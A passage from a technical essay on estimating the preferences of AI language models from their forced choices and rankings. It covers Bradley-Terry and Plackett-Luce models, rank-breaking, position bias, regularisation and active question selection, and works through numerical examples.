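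Suppose half of the reasoning texts leave B ahead by 4 points and the other half leave it behind by 2. B's average lead is 1 point, which would give a probability of 0.731, but the actual probability is (0.982 + 0.119)/2, or 0.551. In a simple logit, halving the temperature for the final answer only would double the log-odds and raise this probability to 0.600. Here the probability falls to 0.509, because each text now nearly determines the answer and the two kinds of text are equally common. Temperature therefore no longer acts as the scale of a single set of utilities.

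Buchanan and Foster asked four of their open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. In all four, the estimated κ rose and the estimated position bias became larger. In the smaller Llama model, κ rose from 0.04 to 0.18. The utilities that describe a model's immediate answers may therefore poorly predict its answers after reasoning.

### Decoding noise and prompt variation

*Decoding noise* is the randomness in a model's answers when the prompt stays the same. Using the token scores or repeating the prompt enough times can eliminate it. *Prompt variation* is the change in the scores when someone rewords the question, reorders the options or alters the layout. The Gumbel-max trick does not determine the size or distribution of this change. A thousand answers to one wording give a good estimate of the score gap for that wording, but no information about the gap for another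 wording.

Standard errors can therefore give a false impression of precision. With their main prompt, Buchanan and Foster estimate a risk-aversion parameter, which measures how heavily a model penalizes risk, of 0.0091 for the smaller Llama model, with a standard error of 0.0004. When they presented the same kinds of portfolios in a compact table, the estimate was 0.0002, a difference of more than twenty times the standard error. Estimates for other models varied much less. Those for Google's Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across all three wordings they tried.

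Researchers can separate the two sources of variation by holding the noise fixed. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a system for generating alternative versions of students' writing, recovers Gumbel noise that could have produced the original text, changes the prompt, and applies the same noise to the new scores. If researchers did this with a forced choice, any change in the answer would come from the prompt.

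With more than two options, however, the result depends on the sampler. Suppose options A, B and C start with equal probabilities, and a new wording raises only A's score, changing the probabilities to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With fixed Gumbel noise, an answer of C can stay the same or change to A, but it can't change to B, because B's score hasn't risen relative to C's. On a roulette wheel with the slots in alphabetical order, a spin of 0.7 lands on C under the old wording and on B under the new one. The two samplers therefore produce the same choice probabilities but can differ in how a particular answer would have changed under the new wording.

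Experiments that vary the temperature give a rough idea of how much of the fitted error is decoding noise. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose among gambles on the colour of balls drawn from urns. GPT-4o first wrote a short assessment of each gamble, then chose based on those assessments. Helzner fitted a logit model with a sensitivity parameter that multiplies each gamble's expected utility, so a higher value means less random error. If decoding noise in the final choice were the only error, sensitivity would be inversely proportional to temperature, so it would be five times as high at temperature 0.3 as at 1.5. The estimates were 107 at 0.3 and 52 at 1.5, a ratio of about two. Even the upper end of the 90% interval at 0.3 is less than five times the lower end of the interval at 1.5.

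At temperature 0, where there is almost no decoding noise, the estimated sensitivity was 110. A chooser that always took the gamble with the highest expected utility would have produced a far higher estimate, even though Helzner's statistical method would have limited it somewhat. Much of the error in the fitted model must therefore come from sources other than decoding noise, such as the written assessments, the order of the gambles, or choices that don't follow expected utility. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear trend with temperature, but they were too imprecise to rule one out. Helzner calculated that the data from a similar task with insurance claims were insufficient to reliably detect a decline in Claude's sensitivity as steep as GPT-4o's.

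## Rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

A forced choice shows only the AI's top option. If a researcher instead asks the AI to rank the whole menu, a single answer covers every pair of options, or 45 pairs for ten portfolios. The *Plackett-Luce model*, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, extends the multinomial logit to rankings. Koyejo notes that it is also called the rank-ordered logit or exploded logit.

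### A ranking as a series of choices

The model treats a ranking as repeated choice without replacement. The AI fills first place with a multinomial logit choice from the full menu, fills second place with a multinomial logit choice from the options that remain, and continues until only one is left. The systematic utilities stay the same throughout. The probability of a complete ranking is therefore a product with one factor for every place except the last:

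exp(V of the option in that place) / [sum of exp(V) over that option and all those ranked below it]

The three portfolios X, Y and Z from the earlier example have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. X comes first with probability 0.665. If X is first, Y comes second with probability 2.718/3.718, or 0.731. The order X, Y, Z therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, and X, Z, Y has probability 0.665 × 0.269 = 0.179. With only two options, the formula has a single factor and is the Bradley-Terry model.

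### Sorting utilities with Gumbel errors

The same probabilities arise if the AI draws one Gumbel error for each option, adds it to V, and sorts the totals from highest to lowest. The top option clearly follows the multinomial logit. It is less obvious that second place follows the same logit among the remaining options, because we already know that their totals fell short of the winner's.

This turns out not to matter. Take any set of options and write W for the sum of exp(V) over it. The probability that option i has the highest total in the set, and that this total is below some number m, comes from the same integral as the logit formula, stopped at t = m − V(i):

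[exp(V(i)) / W] · exp(−W · exp(−m))

The first factor doesn't contain m, and the second doesn't depend on which option won. So which option has the highest total is independent of how high that total is. For Y and Z, knowing that both totals fell below X's limits how high the larger one can be, but the probability that Y's is larger stays at 0.731. The same argument applies to each later place. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, call this the Gumbel-top-k trick and use it to draw several sentences from a language model without duplicates.

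Yellott's alarm clocks give a shorter proof, which *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) also uses. The ranking is the order in which the clocks ring. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so when X's clock rings, the remaining times for Y and Z have the same distribution as if their clocks had just started.

For most other error distributions, sorting one set of totals and drawing new errors for each place give different ranking probabilities. With mirrored Gumbel errors, the ranking X, Z, Y has probability 0.216 if the AI sorts one set of totals, and 0.702 × 0.269 = 0.189 if it draws new errors for each place. With ordinary Gumbel errors, both procedures give 0.179, so we can't tell from rankings that fit the Plackett-Luce model perfectly whether the AI's utilities varied once per ranking or once per place.

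### Best first or worst first

An AI could also fill the places from the bottom, by naming the worst portfolio, crossing it out and naming the worst of the rest. The natural model for this uses the same formula with every utility negated. Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, call the two procedures repeated selection and repeated elimination. They assign different probabilities to the same rankings:

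| Ranking | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| X, Z, Y | 0.179 | 0.216 |
| Y, X, Z | 0.216 | 0.179 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.029 | 0.066 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| Z, Y, X | 0.024 | 0.024 |

(The top and bottom rows agree only because the three utilities are evenly spaced.)

Sorting with mirrored Gumbel errors would also produce the worst-first column. Negating the utilities, adding Gumbel errors and reading the sorted list from the bottom gives the same order as subtracting the errors from the original utilities. Mirrored and ordinary errors give the same pairwise probabilities, so only menus of three or more options can distinguish the two columns.

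The wording of the prompt therefore matters, because a researcher who asks for the worst option first and then fits the best-first formula will generally get the wrong utilities. A chooser can also mix the two procedures. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (Colonius, 2020) describes a model by Anthony Marley in which the chooser builds the ranking from any sequence of best and worst choices. An AI told to list options from best to worst may still eliminate them from the bottom while it reasons, so the order of the written list isn't enough to determine which formula applies.

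### Partial rankings

Often the AI ranks only its top few options. To get the probability of this *top-k ranking*, the analyst multiplies only the first k factors of the Plackett-Luce product. A top-1 ranking is therefore an ordinary choice. Ragain and Ugander fitted one set of parameters to election ballots of every length, since voters could rank as many candidates as they liked.

For other incomplete answers, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the complete rankings compatible with the answer. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives an example in which a correct response must rank above two incorrect ones, but the incorrect ones have no order between them. For the portfolios, "X is best" covers two rankings with a total probability of 0.486 + 0.179 = 0.665, which equals the logit probability. "Z is worst" also covers two rankings, with a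 total of 0.702. The sums get long quickly because the number of compatible rankings grows with the number of options. With ten options, 362,880 rankings put a particular one last. But the sum for "X ranks above Y" reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, however many other options there are.

Interpreting a top-k ranking also requires assuming that the AI considered the options it left out and placed them lower. If the AI omitted a portfolio because it refused to discuss that option, counting the omission as a low rank would be a mistake.

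Ties are another difficulty. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring their Alignment* (2025) argues that a language model cannot express indifference when it ranks a whole list at once. Under the Plackett-Luce model, an AI that is indifferent between Y and Z would rank each above the other in about half of many rankings. But the AI may instead keep the order in which the prompt listed them. If Y was listed before Z, it will then appear to be strictly preferred unless the researcher shuffles the list.

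### Why the implied pairs are not separate answers

*Rank-breaking* splits a ranking into pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model as if the AI had compared each pair separately. For a ranking of ten portfolios, this treats one answer as 45, which overstates the evidence. If X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X must be above Z, so the pair of X and Z adds no information. A single high random error in X's utility also raises X in all nine of its pairs at once.

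When all the options have equal utilities, one complete ranking of n options gives as much information as 2(n − H) independent answers about randomly chosen pairs, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. That comes to 2.3 answers for three options, 5.4 for five and 14.1 for ten. A ranking of ten is still a lot of information for one prompt, as much as nearly eight separate choices of a favourite from the same menu. But an analyst who counts it as 45 independent answers, one for each pair, will report standard errors only about half as large as they should be.

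The estimates themselves may still be sound. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, worked out which ways of breaking rankings into pairs are *consistent* if the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, meaning that the estimates converge on the true values as the number of rankings grows. An analyst can use all the pairs, only those that involve at least one of the top k places, only those within the bottom k places, or only those formed by the option in one given place and each option below it.

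Comparing only neighbours in the ranking does not give consistent estimates unless all the utilities are equal. Of the six possible rankings of the three portfolios, four have X and Z as neighbours. X is higher in two of these (X, Z, Y and Y, X, Z), with a total probability of 0.394, and Z is higher in the other two, with a total of 0.095. This gives odds of about 4.2 to 1 for X over Z, when the true odds are 7.4 to 1. The most likely ranking has Y between X and Z, so leaving it out removes much of the evidence that X is far ahead. In simulations with up to 1,000 rankings, Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that using only neighbouring pairs gave clearly worse estimates than using all pairs.

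Breaking also loses some information, even with corrected standard errors. With equal utilities, the loss is about 4% for three options, 8% for five and 13% for ten, so it is small for short lists.

Asking about each pair separately can reveal cyclic preferences, which a ranking cannot show. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had to say whom a runaway car should hit, it tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues attribute such cycles to a mixture of several orderings. If asked to rank the three people, the model would have had to contradict one of those answers, and a single ranking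 would have looked coherent.

### When an AI writes the list

A language model writes a ranked list one item at a time, and the softmax gives each step the logit form. The Plackett-Luce model also requires that naming one item does not change the relative odds of the remaining items, but nothing in the software guarantees this.

Suppose that when the AI is about to write its first label, the token for Y scores 1 point more than the token for Z. The AI then writes X and computes new scores for second place, with "1. X" now in its text. Under the Plackett-Luce model, Y must still score 1 point more than Z, whether the list began with X or some other portfolio W. This condition could easily fail. If X is a cautious portfolio, an AI that has just named it may then favour the safer of Y and Z. The AI may also have started copying the order in which the prompt lists the portfolios.

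Language models violate a closely related requirement. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested whether a language-model judge's odds of choosing one chatbot answer over another stay the same when a third answer, similar to one of the two, is added. The estimates suggested that the odds shifted in seven of eight combinations of judge and type of similarity, and the statistical evidence was clear in five.

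A researcher could avoid the problem by drawing the entire ranking from the AI's scores for first place, crossing out each label after it is used. By the Gumbel-top-k trick, such rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, whatever the scores are, so a good fit would not be evidence about the AI. To test whether one set of utilities describes the AI's choices at every place in the ranking, the researcher needs lists that the AI writes itself or its answers to fresh questions about smaller menus.

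### Comparing first places with later places

An analyst can test the Plackett-Luce model using complete rankings alone. The analyst estimates the utilities once from first places and once from later places, treating each later place as a choice from the remaining options. If the model holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by sampling error.

Suppose an AI ranks the three portfolios 1,000 times, in separate sessions, and puts X first 665 times, Y 245 times and Z 90 times. The first-place counts give log-odds of Y over Z of log(245/90), or 1.00. Among the 665 rankings with X first, the model predicts that Y will come second about 486 times. If Y instead came second 399 times and Z 266 times, the log-odds would be only 0.41. The difference is about four standard errors, which would count strongly against the model.

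With a longer menu, the analyst can fit one set of utilities to all places in the rankings, then fit one set to first place and another to the later places, and compare the log-likelihoods. If the model is right and there are enough rankings, twice the increase in log-likelihood should follow a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of options.

If the test fails, the pattern of the failure can suggest why. If all the log-odds shrink by the same factor after first place, the AI may have the same utilities but larger random errors further down the list. If only the odds between Y and Z change, and only after X, naming X has altered how the AI compares them. The test can also detect errors that aren't Gumbel. For example, if the AI sorted totals with mirrored Gumbel errors, the log-odds of Y over Z would be 1.52 for first place and 0.81 for second place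 after X.

There is some reason to check Plackett-Luce's fit most carefully in the later places of a ranking. Ragain and Ugander fitted several models to rankings of sushi, election candidates, racing drivers and search results. Models that let the odds between two options depend on which others remained predicted first place about as well as Plackett-Luce, but predicted the next few places much better.

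### Rankings that language models have produced

Recent studies mostly use AI-produced rankings to measure something other than the AI's preferences. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, had language models rank short texts by how strongly each expresses a given value, such as benevolence or fairness. They took 10,000 texts per value and fitted a separate Plackett-Luce model for each value. A text's estimated "utility" therefore reflects how strongly the language models judged it to express that value, and an AI could rank a text highly without favouring the value at all. Most of the rankings contained only two texts, and for those the Plackett-Luce model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

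The results give a reason to prefer comparisons to direct ratings. When several language models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, the average variance between them was 12.6, compared with 2.1 for scores based on rankings. The sign of the score flipped in 48% of cases with direct ratings and 29% with rankings. Scaling could explain some of this, because scores bunched near zero vary less whatever the method. But rescaling can't explain why accuracy against human labels on pairs of texts also rose, from 77.4% to 84.2%.

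In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) compared the full Plackett-Luce formula with rank-breaking. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna three to five images of a simulated robot arm and had it rank them by progress on a task, such as opening a drawer. Using the same number of queries for each, they trained one reward model on the complete rankings and another on all the pairs those rankings implied. They then used each model to train the robot.

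Neither method was clearly better. The best Plackett-Luce version succeeded 86% of the time on average, and in each of the three environments at least one of the three list lengths matched or beat the other methods. That standard is lenient, because one of three lengths may do well by luck. One of the two ranking-based methods had the highest average success among the preference-based methods in two of the environments. A small difference is roughly what the calculation for equal utilities would suggest, because breaking up lists of three to five items loses less than a tenth of the information.

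It can also be unclear whose preferences an AI's ranking describes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. The simulated participants reproduced the overall order of the chatbots but were much worse at reproducing individual people's preferences, falling well short of the real participants' consistency with themselves. A chatbot's position on the screen also influenced the simulated participants more strongly than the real ones. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's rankings would combine its guesses about another person's taste with its own position bias, and the Plackett-Luce formula has no term that separates them.

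## Estimating utilities from an AI's answers

The worked examples so far started from known utilities and calculated how often an AI would choose each option. A researcher doesn't know the utilities, so she chooses the menus, writes each one in several wordings and orders, collects the AI's answers, and looks for the utilities that make those answers most probable.

### From prompts to counts

A researcher can estimate a separate utility for every option without asking about every pair, but the pairs she asks about must connect all the options. If an AI compares portfolios only with portfolios and pets only with pets, its answers don't show whether it prefers a given portfolio to a given pet. Mazeika and colleagues begin with a random set of pairs in which every option appears equally often.

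To explain utility by attributes such as return and risk, a researcher needs menus in which the attributes vary separately. If every extra point of return came with the same amount of extra risk, an AI that cared a little about return and nothing about risk could give the same answers as one that cared a lot about both.

Buchanan and Foster built their portfolios from a grid of 17 expected returns and 10 standard deviations. They discarded pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, since any AI that likes return and dislikes risk should choose that portfolio. They then used an algorithm to select from the remaining pairs one at a time, to favor large differences in return and risk with little correlation between the two differences.

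The researcher then presents each pair in both orders, preferably in several wordings, and records the order and wording with every answer. She also has to decide what to do with replies that name neither option. Buchanan and Foster exclude these replies from the estimation and report their frequency separately. This is reasonable unless the AI's chance of refusing depends on which option it would otherwise have chosen.

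### The likelihood for free utilities

Suppose the AI has compared options i and j in n(i,j) answers and chosen i in y(i,j) of them. Write p(i,j) for the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing i, which depends only on V(i) − V(j). If the answers are independent, the log-likelihood is

log L = sum over pairs of [ y(i,j) · log p(i,j) + (n(i,j) − y(i,j)) · log(1 − p(i,j)) ]

The *maximum likelihood estimates* are the utilities that maximize this sum. The researcher sets one utility to zero because only differences between utilities affect the probabilities. At the maximum, each option's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number of wins. For larger menus, each answer adds the utility of the chosen option minus the log-sum, and a ranking adds one such term for every place except the last.

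Mazeika and colleagues use a *Thurstonian model*, which has Gaussian errors, and give each outcome its own error variance as well as its own mean. The log-likelihood has the same form with a different formula for p(i,j), but 500 outcomes require almost 1,000 parameters.

With a single pair, the calculation takes one line. If the AI chooses X over Y in 15 of 20 answers, the best estimate of the probability is 0.75, so the estimated utility gap is log(15/5), or 1.10. Its standard error is approximately

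√(1/15 + 1/5) = 0.52

A 95% confidence interval for the utility gap runs from about 0.09 to 2.11, which corresponds to probabilities of choosing X from 0.52 to 0.89. The observed answers are about 14 times as probable with a gap of 1.10 as with no gap. This is fairly good evidence that the AI favours X in this prompt, but the strength of the preference is very uncertain. Halving the standard error would require four times as many answers.

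Answers about some pairs can help estimate the utility gap between others. Suppose the AI also chooses Y over Z in 15 of 20 answers, and nobody asks it about X and Z. The estimated gap between X and Z is then 2.20, with a standard error of 0.73. Asking about X and Z directly 20 times would give about the same precision, with a standard error of 0.75 if the AI chose X with probability 0.9. Combining the direct and indirect estimates would reduce the standard error to 0.52.

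In general, the variances combine like electrical resistances. They add along a chain of comparisons, and a second chain between the same two options lowers the variance of the estimated difference in their utilities. But using indirect comparisons this way assumes that a single set of utilities underlies all the answers.

### Utilities built from attributes

Instead of giving each option its own utility, the researcher can write utility as a weighted sum of attributes:

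V(i) = b₁ · x₁(i) + b₂ · x₂(i) + …

The likelihood stays the same, but now she maximises it over the weights. *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, which describes a statistical software package, notes that standard regression programs can fit such models.

Buchanan and Foster use

V = μ − β · R

where μ is a portfolio's expected return, R is the sum of its squared standard deviation and squared return, and β is the risk-aversion parameter. The log-odds of choosing B over A are then

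γ₁ · (difference in μ) + γ₂ · (difference in R)

where γ₁ is κ/τ, the slope from utility to token score divided by the temperature, and γ₂ is −β times γ₁. The risk aversion is therefore β = −γ₂/γ₁, and the unknown temperature cancels out.

In their example question about portfolios A (5% return, 10% standard deviation) and B (12% and 20%), the difference in μ is 7 and the difference in R is 419. Suppose the AI chooses B in 15 of 20 answers. This gives one equation with two unknowns:

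7γ₁ + 419γ₂ = 1.10

A second menu is needed. Suppose the researcher replaces B with a portfolio C that has a return of 8% and the same standard deviation of 20%, and the AI chooses C over A in 8 of 20 answers. The second equation is

3γ₁ + 339γ₂ = −0.41

Solving the two gives γ₁ = 0.49 and γ₂ = −0.0055, so β is about 0.011. Its standard error is about 0.002, calculated with the delta method, an approximation that converts uncertainty in the slopes into uncertainty in their ratio. The approximation works poorly when γ₁ is close to zero, because small changes in γ₁ then change the ratio a lot.

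Two slopes can always fit two menus perfectly, even if the formula is wrong, so testing the formula takes a third menu. Giving each of the 170 portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's grid its own utility would require 169 free utility differences. Estimating two slopes takes far fewer answers and also gives predictions for portfolios that the AI has never seen. But if the AI's choices depend on something the formula omits, such as a dislike of returns below 5%, some of the resulting error will end up in the estimate of β.

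### When no finite estimate exists

Suppose the AI chooses X over Y in all 20 answers. If p is the probability of choosing X, the likelihood is p²⁰, which rises as p approaches 1. Because p reaches 1 only when the utility gap is infinite, a larger finite gap always fits the answers better than a smaller one.

Twenty identical answers don't show that the AI's preference is infinitely strong, because they would still occur about 5% of the time if the true probability of that answer were 0.86. The data therefore support a lower limit of about 1.8 on the utility gap, but no upper limit.

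With more options, the estimates are finite exactly when, for every way of splitting the options into two groups, the AI has chosen some option from each group over one from the other at least once. The mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. found this condition in 1957. To check it, draw an arrow from i to j whenever the AI has chosen i over j at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains that Ford's condition holds if you can get from any option to any other by following the arrows.

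Unanimous answers about some pairs are therefore harmless if choices in other pairs lead from the losing option back to the winning one. If the AI always chooses X over Z, but sometimes chooses Y over X and sometimes Z over Y, all three utilities are finite. However, asking questions that connect all the options isn't sufficient. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a researcher can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results.

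Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show what can still be estimated when the condition fails. Suppose the AI gives mixed answers when choosing between two portfolios or between two pets, but always chooses a portfolio over a pet. The estimated utility gaps within each pair are finite, but the gap between the pairs is infinite. If the researcher never asked the AI to compare a portfolio with a pet, every value for the gap between the pairs would fit the answers equally well.

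Finite estimates can also be misleading. Suppose an AI chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each in 20 of 20 answers. Ford's condition holds, and the maximum likelihood estimates of the three utilities are equal. The fitted model therefore gives each option in a pair a 50% probability of being chosen, although the AI never varied its answer for any pair. The utilities alone would make this AI look indifferent, so it is important to compare the fitted probabilities with the observed choice frequencies.

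The same problem can arise when utilities depend on attributes. If some value of β correctly predicts every answer, the likelihood keeps rising as γ₁ grows, and the answers only narrow β down to a range. This is most likely when a model answers almost deterministically and there are few menus.

### What regularisation adds

*Regularisation* means subtracting a penalty for large utilities from the log-likelihood, which guarantees finite estimates. For a single pair, a common penalty is the squared gap divided by 2s². This is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any answers, that the gap comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The estimate is then the most probable gap given this assumption, called a *prior*, and the answers.

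The prior has much more influence on unanimous answers than on mixed ones:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated gap, 15 of 20 answers | Estimated gap, 20 of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 4.67 |
| No prior | 1.10 | infinite |

If the AI picks one option in 15 of 20 answers, any moderately wide prior gives nearly the same estimate of the utility gap. If it picks that option in all 20, the estimate more than doubles as the prior widens, so a reported gap of 3.18 would mainly reflect the researcher's decision to set s to 2.

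A simpler remedy is to add half an answer to each option's count. Twenty unanimous answers then give an estimated utility gap of log(20.5/0.5), or 3.71. But ten give 3.04 and a hundred give 5.30, so when answers are unanimous, the estimated gap depends only on how many times the researcher asked.

Regularisation also produces estimates where there is no evidence. If nobody asked the AI to compare portfolios with pets, a prior that centres every utility on zero will give the two groups the same average utility. The software will report this like any other estimate, and readers can't tell that it came from the prior unless the researcher publishes the list of comparisons.

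### Finding the maximum

For more than two options, the maximum likelihood estimates generally have no closed form, and a computer has to approach them in steps. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes a method called *minorization–maximization*, or MM. It works with the weights w(i) = exp(V(i)), which turn the log-likelihood into

sum over options of W(i) · log w(i) − sum over pairs of n(i,j) · log(w(i) + w(j))

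where W(i) is the number of times the AI chose option i. The second sum causes the difficulty because it ties the weights together. The algorithm replaces each −log(w(i) + w(j)) with a straight line that touches it at the current weights and lies below it everywhere else. The result is a simpler function that never exceeds the log-likelihood and equals it at the current weights, so increasing the simpler function must increase the log-likelihood as well. In the simpler function, each weight appears separately, and its best value is

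new w(i) = W(i) / [sum over j of n(i,j) / (w(i) + w(j))]

The computer repeats this until the weights stop changing. In the earlier example, the AI chose X over Y in 15 of 20 answers, and Y over Z in 15 of 20. If all weights start at 1, the first round gives 1.5 for X, 1 for Y and 0.5 for Z. The estimated odds of X over Y are therefore 1.5 after the first round. They rise to 2 after the second and 2.36 after the third, and approach the correct value of 3 with further rounds.

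Ford had already described this procedure for pairs, and Hunter extended it to a wide class of related models. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) lists Luce's choice model, the Plackett-Luce model and a model with ties among the models this approach can fit. Many programs instead use Newton's method, which typically takes fewer steps but more computation per step. Both methods reach the same answer if a finite maximum exists, because the log-likelihood has only one peak.

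If no finite maximum exists, the algorithm keeps updating its estimates until it reaches its step limit. Butler and Whelan say this is usually why such a procedure hits its limit. A utility of 14 in a table of results might therefore be only the value at which the software stopped. A weak prior doesn't entirely solve the problem. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020) found in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* that convergence can become arbitrarily slow as the prior flattens.

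### Choosing the next question

A sampled answer provides more information about a utility gap when the gap is smaller. The information is p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability. This is 0.25 when the AI is indifferent and 0.018 when the gap is 4, so one answer about an evenly matched pair provides as much information about its gap as 14 answers about a pair with a gap of 4.

The researcher doesn't know which pairs are evenly matched until she has some answers, so Buchanan and Foster recommend two waves of questions. The first covers a broad range of menus to get rough estimates, and the second concentrates on menus where those estimates predict that the AI is nearly indifferent. Their own study used only the first wave, with the same menus for every model, to make the models easier to compare.

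Mazeika and colleagues repeat the second step many times. After fitting utilities to the first random set of pairs, they look for new pairs of outcomes that have similar estimated utilities and have appeared in few comparisons. They ask the model about a batch of these pairs, then fit the utilities again. They report that this predicts the model's preferences more accurately than asking about the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

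Such *active selection* can make large gaps harder to estimate accurately. If most questions concern close pairs, the estimated distance between the best and worst outcomes is a sum of many small steps. Ten steps with 20 answers each, all near indifference, would have a combined standard error of 1.41. If the assumed distribution of the random errors is slightly wrong, the resulting inaccuracies can also accumulate across the steps, with few direct comparisons of distant outcomes to reveal them. It would be sensible to set aside some questions for randomly chosen pairs.

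Mazeika and colleagues also mention an optional last step, in which the researcher uses the fitted model to predict answers for pairs the AI wasn't asked about, adds the predictions that are confident enough, and fits the utilities again. These predictions contain no new evidence about the AI, so counting them as data would make the standard errors too small and the fit look better than it is.

### Regression on token scores

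When token scores are visible, the researcher doesn't need a likelihood for the choices. She can read the score gap between "A" and "B" from each prompt and use ordinary regression to explain it. Buchanan and Foster fit

score gap = α + θ₁ · (difference in μ) + θ₂ · (difference in R) + η

where α is a constant advantage for the option labelled A and η is whatever the formula fails to explain. The slope θ₁ estimates κ, and −θ₂/θ₁ estimates β. With free utilities, the same method chooses the V values whose differences come closest to the observed gaps.

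Reading the token scores takes far fewer questions than counting answers. Counting would take more than 2,000 repetitions of one prompt to estimate a gap of 1.10 with a standard error of 0.05, whereas one reading of the scores gives the gap exactly. Using the scores also avoids infinite estimates, because they are finite even when the model would give the same answer a thousand times in a row.

But η, unlike the random error in the choice model, measures how far the formula's predictions are from the scores. Asking again would produce the same scores, so more repetitions can't reduce η. Suppose the score gaps are 2 for X over Y, 2 for Y over Z and only 1 for X over Z. The best-fitting utilities put X ahead of Y by 1 and Y ahead of Z by 1, so X is ahead of Z by 2. Every fitted gap is off by 1 point, even though the scores contain no measurement error.

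The two kinds of estimator also weight menus differently. Regression on token scores gives a 1-point error the same weight whether the model is nearly indifferent or nearly certain. The likelihood for sampled answers gives little weight to errors where the model is nearly certain, because they hardly change the probabilities. This doesn't matter if the relationship between utilities and scores is linear, but if scores level off at large utility differences, the two methods will estimate different slopes for the same AI. κ estimated from an open-weight model's token scores may therefore not be comparable with κ estimated from a proprietary model's answers.

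### Correcting for position

Suppose an AI's utility for X exceeds its utility for Y by 1, but whichever option is listed first, under the label "A", gets a bonus of 3. When X is listed first, the log-odds of choosing it are 1 + 3 = 4, so the AI chooses it with probability 0.982. When X is listed second, the log-odds are 1 − 3 = −2, and the probability is 0.119.

Averaging the two probabilities removes the AI's apparent preference for whichever option came first and correctly puts X ahead, but it underestimates the utility gap. The average is 0.551, which implies a gap of 0.20, a fifth of the true gap.

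Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the gap exactly. The log-odds of answering "A" are 4 when X is first and 2 when Y is first. Swapping the order flips the sign of the utility difference but not of the bonus, so half the difference between the two log-odds is the utility gap, (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and half their sum is the position bias, (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Buchanan and Foster use this half-difference for their open-weight models.

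Averaging probabilities shrinks some gaps proportionally more than others, so the error doesn't cancel when gaps are compared. With the same bias of 3, a true gap of 4 appears as 1.86, which is about nine times the apparent size of a true gap of 1. A constant bias preserves the order of the gaps, but a bias that differs between pairs can change it. For example, a gap of 2 with a bias of 5 appears as 0.09, while a gap of 1 with no bias appears as 1.

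With sampled answers, the half-difference runs into the problem of unanimous answers again. At a probability of 0.982, ten answers will all be the same about five times in six, and the log-odds for that order will be infinite. The solution is to estimate the bias from all the pairs together by adding one parameter to the likelihood:

log-odds of the option listed first = V(first) − V(second) + α

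Butler and Whelan discuss this model in the context of sport, where α is the home advantage, and provide a procedure for checking whether its estimates are finite. The model assumes that α is the same for every pair. The half-difference needs only the weaker assumption that the bias is the same in both orders of a given pair, which matters because Buchanan and Foster found that position bias varied between menus. (With three options, the researcher can present all six orders and average the log-odds.)

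Mazeika and colleagues average the answers from both orders for a different reason. They argue that a model that answers "A" in both orders is expressing indifference, so the correct probability for that pair is 0.5. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently chooses the money when the amount is $10,000 and the car when the amount is $1,000.

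An additive position bias would produce the same pattern, since the bias would decide close choices and the utilities would decide the rest. If so, the AI may still have a preference between the car and $3,000 that the bias hides. Averaging also made the fitted utilities predict new answers better than making no correction did, but that result doesn't favour averaging over the additive model. Token scores would help test for an additive bias, because they would show whether the lead of "A" shrinks when the less valuable option is listed first.

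### Uncertainty within one prompt and across prompts

The standard error of 0.52 for 15 of 20 answers covers only decoding noise, not variation across prompt wordings. Measuring that variation requires asking the question in more than one wording, however many answers are collected for each.

Suppose the AI's utility gap varies from one reasonable wording to another with a standard deviation of 0.8. For an estimate of the average gap over wordings, the variance is approximately

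0.8²/(number of wordings) + 1/(total answers · p(1 − p))

More answers to the same wording reduce only the second term. With 2,000 answers to one wording, the standard error is about 0.80, almost all of it from the choice of wording. Dividing the same 2,000 answers among 20 wordings reduces it to about 0.19, so there is little reason to use only one wording unless the researcher cares only about that wording.

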